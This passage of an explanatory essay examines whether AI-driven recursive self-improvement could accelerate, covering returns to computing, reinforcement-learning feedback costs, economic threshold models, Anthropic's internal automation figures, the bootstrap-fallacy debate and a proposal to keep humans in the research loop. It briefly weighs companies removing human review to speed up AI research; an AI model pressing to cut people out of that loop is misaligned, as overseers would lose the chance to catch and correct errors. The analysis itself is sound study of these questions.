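Even the straight line means sharply falling returns per unit of computing. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, then adding 50 points takes 100,000 times as much computing. Progress can still look steady over time, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms, which gives about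 11. A model could then gain 10 points every year as long as somebody kept paying for the growth.

Reinforcement learning could grow faster than the whole computing budget for a while because it started small. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of the computing used for the model's initial training. Developers could multiply that by 27 before reinforcement learning used as much computing as initial training. But some have already done so, and from here reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

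### The cost of long attempts

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning becomes a very inefficient way to learn as tasks get longer, because the model gets feedback on whether it succeeded only after it finishes an attempt. A pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt gets at most one bit per 10,000 tokens. If a project takes 10 million tokens, the model has to write a thousand times as many tokens for the same amount of information.

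Falling prices offset part of this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. But METR found that the length of tasks models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and estimates for recent models are closer to every four months, or eightfold a year. If the number of tokens per attempt grew in proportion and prices fell fourfold a year, the cost of each result would still double every year at the faster pace, while falling prices would roughly offset the growth at the slower one.

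The argument is good on cost, but it doesn't set a limit on ability. Long projects often produce useful feedback along the way, such as an error when a program fails to run. Some bits of information are also more useful than others. Learning that a research strategy works could help with thousands of later projects, while a bit from ordinary text may only help a model predict an adjective.

### Waiting for the world

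More computing power can't speed up some kinds of feedback. Suppose a system takes 10 days to design an alloy, and testing how the metal wears takes another 30. If the system designs alloys 100 times faster, the cycle shortens from 40 days to 30.1, so the laboratory completes only about a third more cycles a year. Running many tests at once gives more results per cycle, but it doesn't help when each test must be chosen using the result of the last.

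The best reply is that a more capable system would need fewer tests, because it would choose more informative ones and replace some with simulations. That would help a lot in well-understood subjects, but less when the question is about what happens over a long time. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes an Anthropic essay on this point: "More intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use."

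Fields where results can be checked quickly could therefore move far ahead of the rest. An AI in such a loop might become superhuman at mathematics within months, while its progress in medicine depended on how quickly patients fell ill or recovered.

### When AI improves the methods of training

In the wider loop of automated AI research, better algorithms, network designs and training recipes could raise the limits on what AI systems can learn through practice. Each discovery could then speed up the next.

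Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for this to accelerate progress on its own, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing held fixed. Let *A* now be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing. Let *Ȧ* be the speed at which it improves, and *C* the capability of the AI systems. Write ε<sub>X,Y</sub> for the percentage change in *X* caused by a 1% increase in *Y*. The condition is

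$$E = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. Past discoveries can provide tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. The second term is AI's contribution to the search. Better algorithms produce more capable systems, which find further improvements faster.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If *E* = 0.8, each later doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. If *E* = 1, every doubling takes a year. If *E* = 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years in total. That is physically impossible, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before then, but they say nobody knows at what point.

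Progress can continue even if *E* is below 1. At *E* = 0.8, efficiency in this model still grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the fifth power of time. Superintelligence could therefore still arrive without runaway acceleration, though it would take longer.

History suggests that the first term is too small to produce acceleration on its own. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and others, 2020) studied industries from farming to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this term was well below 1 in those industries, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of software have also found that past discoveries alone are not enough. The case for acceleration therefore depends on AI's contribution.

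### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so efficiency has risen in proportion to research effort. Raising efficiency by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

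The researchers compared that threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

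The conclusion is reasonable, but the inputs are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. Research as a whole also speeds up by less than individual tasks do, because it needs computing as well as labour. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, which Anthropic's reported gain would exceed.

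An average over 16 points may also hide a rise in the latest ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies rarely devote so much more of their computing to tools that don't help, but the increase doesn't show how much faster the research went.

### Why an acceleration might not last

AI might help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and improving that process further adds almost nothing. Some processes can also improve only a little. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress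 accelerates until the unimproved parts limit it.

Experiments are another likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips could think of many more experiments but would lack the computing to run most of them. Past algorithmic advances have also tended to help most at large scale, so better methods may need more computing before they show their value. It is hard to tell whether this pattern is inherent to algorithms or results from what researchers chose to work on while computing was growing.

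Burtsev's model makes a similar threshold easier to picture. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that potential that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* = 3, χ = 0.4 and σ = 1, then 𝓡 = 1.2 and the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. As the remaining ideas get harder and σ rises to 2, 𝓡 falls to 0.6 and the amplification ends, though a scientific breakthrough could restart it.

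In this model, more money and computing can speed up research without changing 𝓡, so rapid progress does not prove that the loop is self-sustaining. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed of amplification, however much research takes place within it. With 𝓡 = 1.5, a boost can grow at most 2.25-fold a year if each new system takes six months to build, and about fivefold if it takes three.

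Companies also learn from one another, so measuring each one separately could miss an acceleration. For example, if each improvement at one of two companies led to further improvements worth 0.7 times as much at that company and 0.4 times as much at the other, neither company would sustain an acceleration alone. Together they could, because each improvement would lead to further improvements worth 1.1 times as much in total.

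### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about automated AI research, and it measured them itself. Chen and colleagues report the company's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

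In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind those percentages. Yet Anthropic has not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These figures are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would work only 35% faster. Even if Claude did 50% of the work, the pace would at most double. Lines of code are an even weaker measure, since an engineer can merge eight times as many lines and still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

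None of these measures shows how much one more point of capability adds to research productivity, which is the quantity the condition depends on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it with a randomised trial, in which a company gives some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compares how much research they complete. Until someone runs such a trial and publishes the result, outsiders have to infer the strength of the loop from activity inside companies that have an interest in how strong it appears.

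### The bootstrap fallacy

Researchers doubted that a machine could keep improving itself long before language models existed. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, explains that many AI researchers called the idea the bootstrap fallacy, after decades of building learning programs that improved for a while and then stopped. The best-known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and for better rules for finding them. Hall says they came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but also stopped improving.

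Supporters of the objection also argued more generally that a system learns quickly only if it starts with strong assumptions about what it will find. Those assumptions limit what it can learn, so a system quick enough to be useful would also be narrow. They added that no animal, including any individual human, shows runaway self-improvement.

Hall's main reply is that science keeps advancing even though individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions. A scientific community contains people with different assumptions, and over time it has replaced one framework with another without any visible upper limit. If a machine could match a research scientist, a group of such machines could do the same. Hall adds that if search always stalled, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life.

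This is a strong reply to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but a weaker reason to expect acceleration, because science kept advancing while the number of scientists grew enormously. The finding by Bloom and others suggests that a fixed number of scientists would have made slower progress over time. AI could provide a growing number of researchers, but only while someone supplied the chips to run them.

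The evidence since 2007 counts against both sides. Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. It is now one of the most successful, which shows that past failures need not continue. But self-play loops for language models still level off, much as Eurisko did, unless people or an environment keep supplying new material.

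Von Neumann's part of the objection, that a machine below some threshold can build only simpler machines, also remains open. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. From a single prompt, the system trained a model and then found ways to improve it, but the new model was far less capable than the system that trained it. This result fits von Neumann's claim, but anyone would have expected it given how little computing power the system had. Conitzer thinks that there is still little direct evidence that an AI can create a significantly better successor on its own, and that the process might fizzle out.

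### Improving together

Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should stop trying to remove people from the process of improving AI. They propose building AI systems that work well with human researchers on everything from choosing a problem to analysing the results. Developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do well on them, as they did for programming.

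They think this would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and because past advances involved many false starts that a capable partner could shorten. They also think it would be safer, because people who take part at every step have more chances to notice that the research is going wrong and can work with the AI on methods for making it safe. They contrast this with the proposal by Silver and Sutton, who concede that agents acting alone give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

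The argument about speed is plausible for now. Chen and colleagues identify the choice of research direction as the main remaining bottleneck, and a person who rules out a bad direction can save months of computing. But the argument weakens as AI improves. If people need one day of a ten-day cycle to judge the results, the cycle can never become more than ten times as fast while they stay in it. A company that trusted its system enough to skip that day could overtake one that did not. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so they need the safety case for human involvement to hold even where that involvement slows the work.

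Keeping people involved doesn't rule out a self-amplifying loop either. In Burtsev's model, the loop depends on how much of each improvement reaches the next system, and a team that tests and adopts AI's ideas efficiently could pass on more than an autonomous system whose ideas often fail. Weston and Foerster expect successful collaboration to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They differ from Silver and Sutton mainly over who should guide the process until then.
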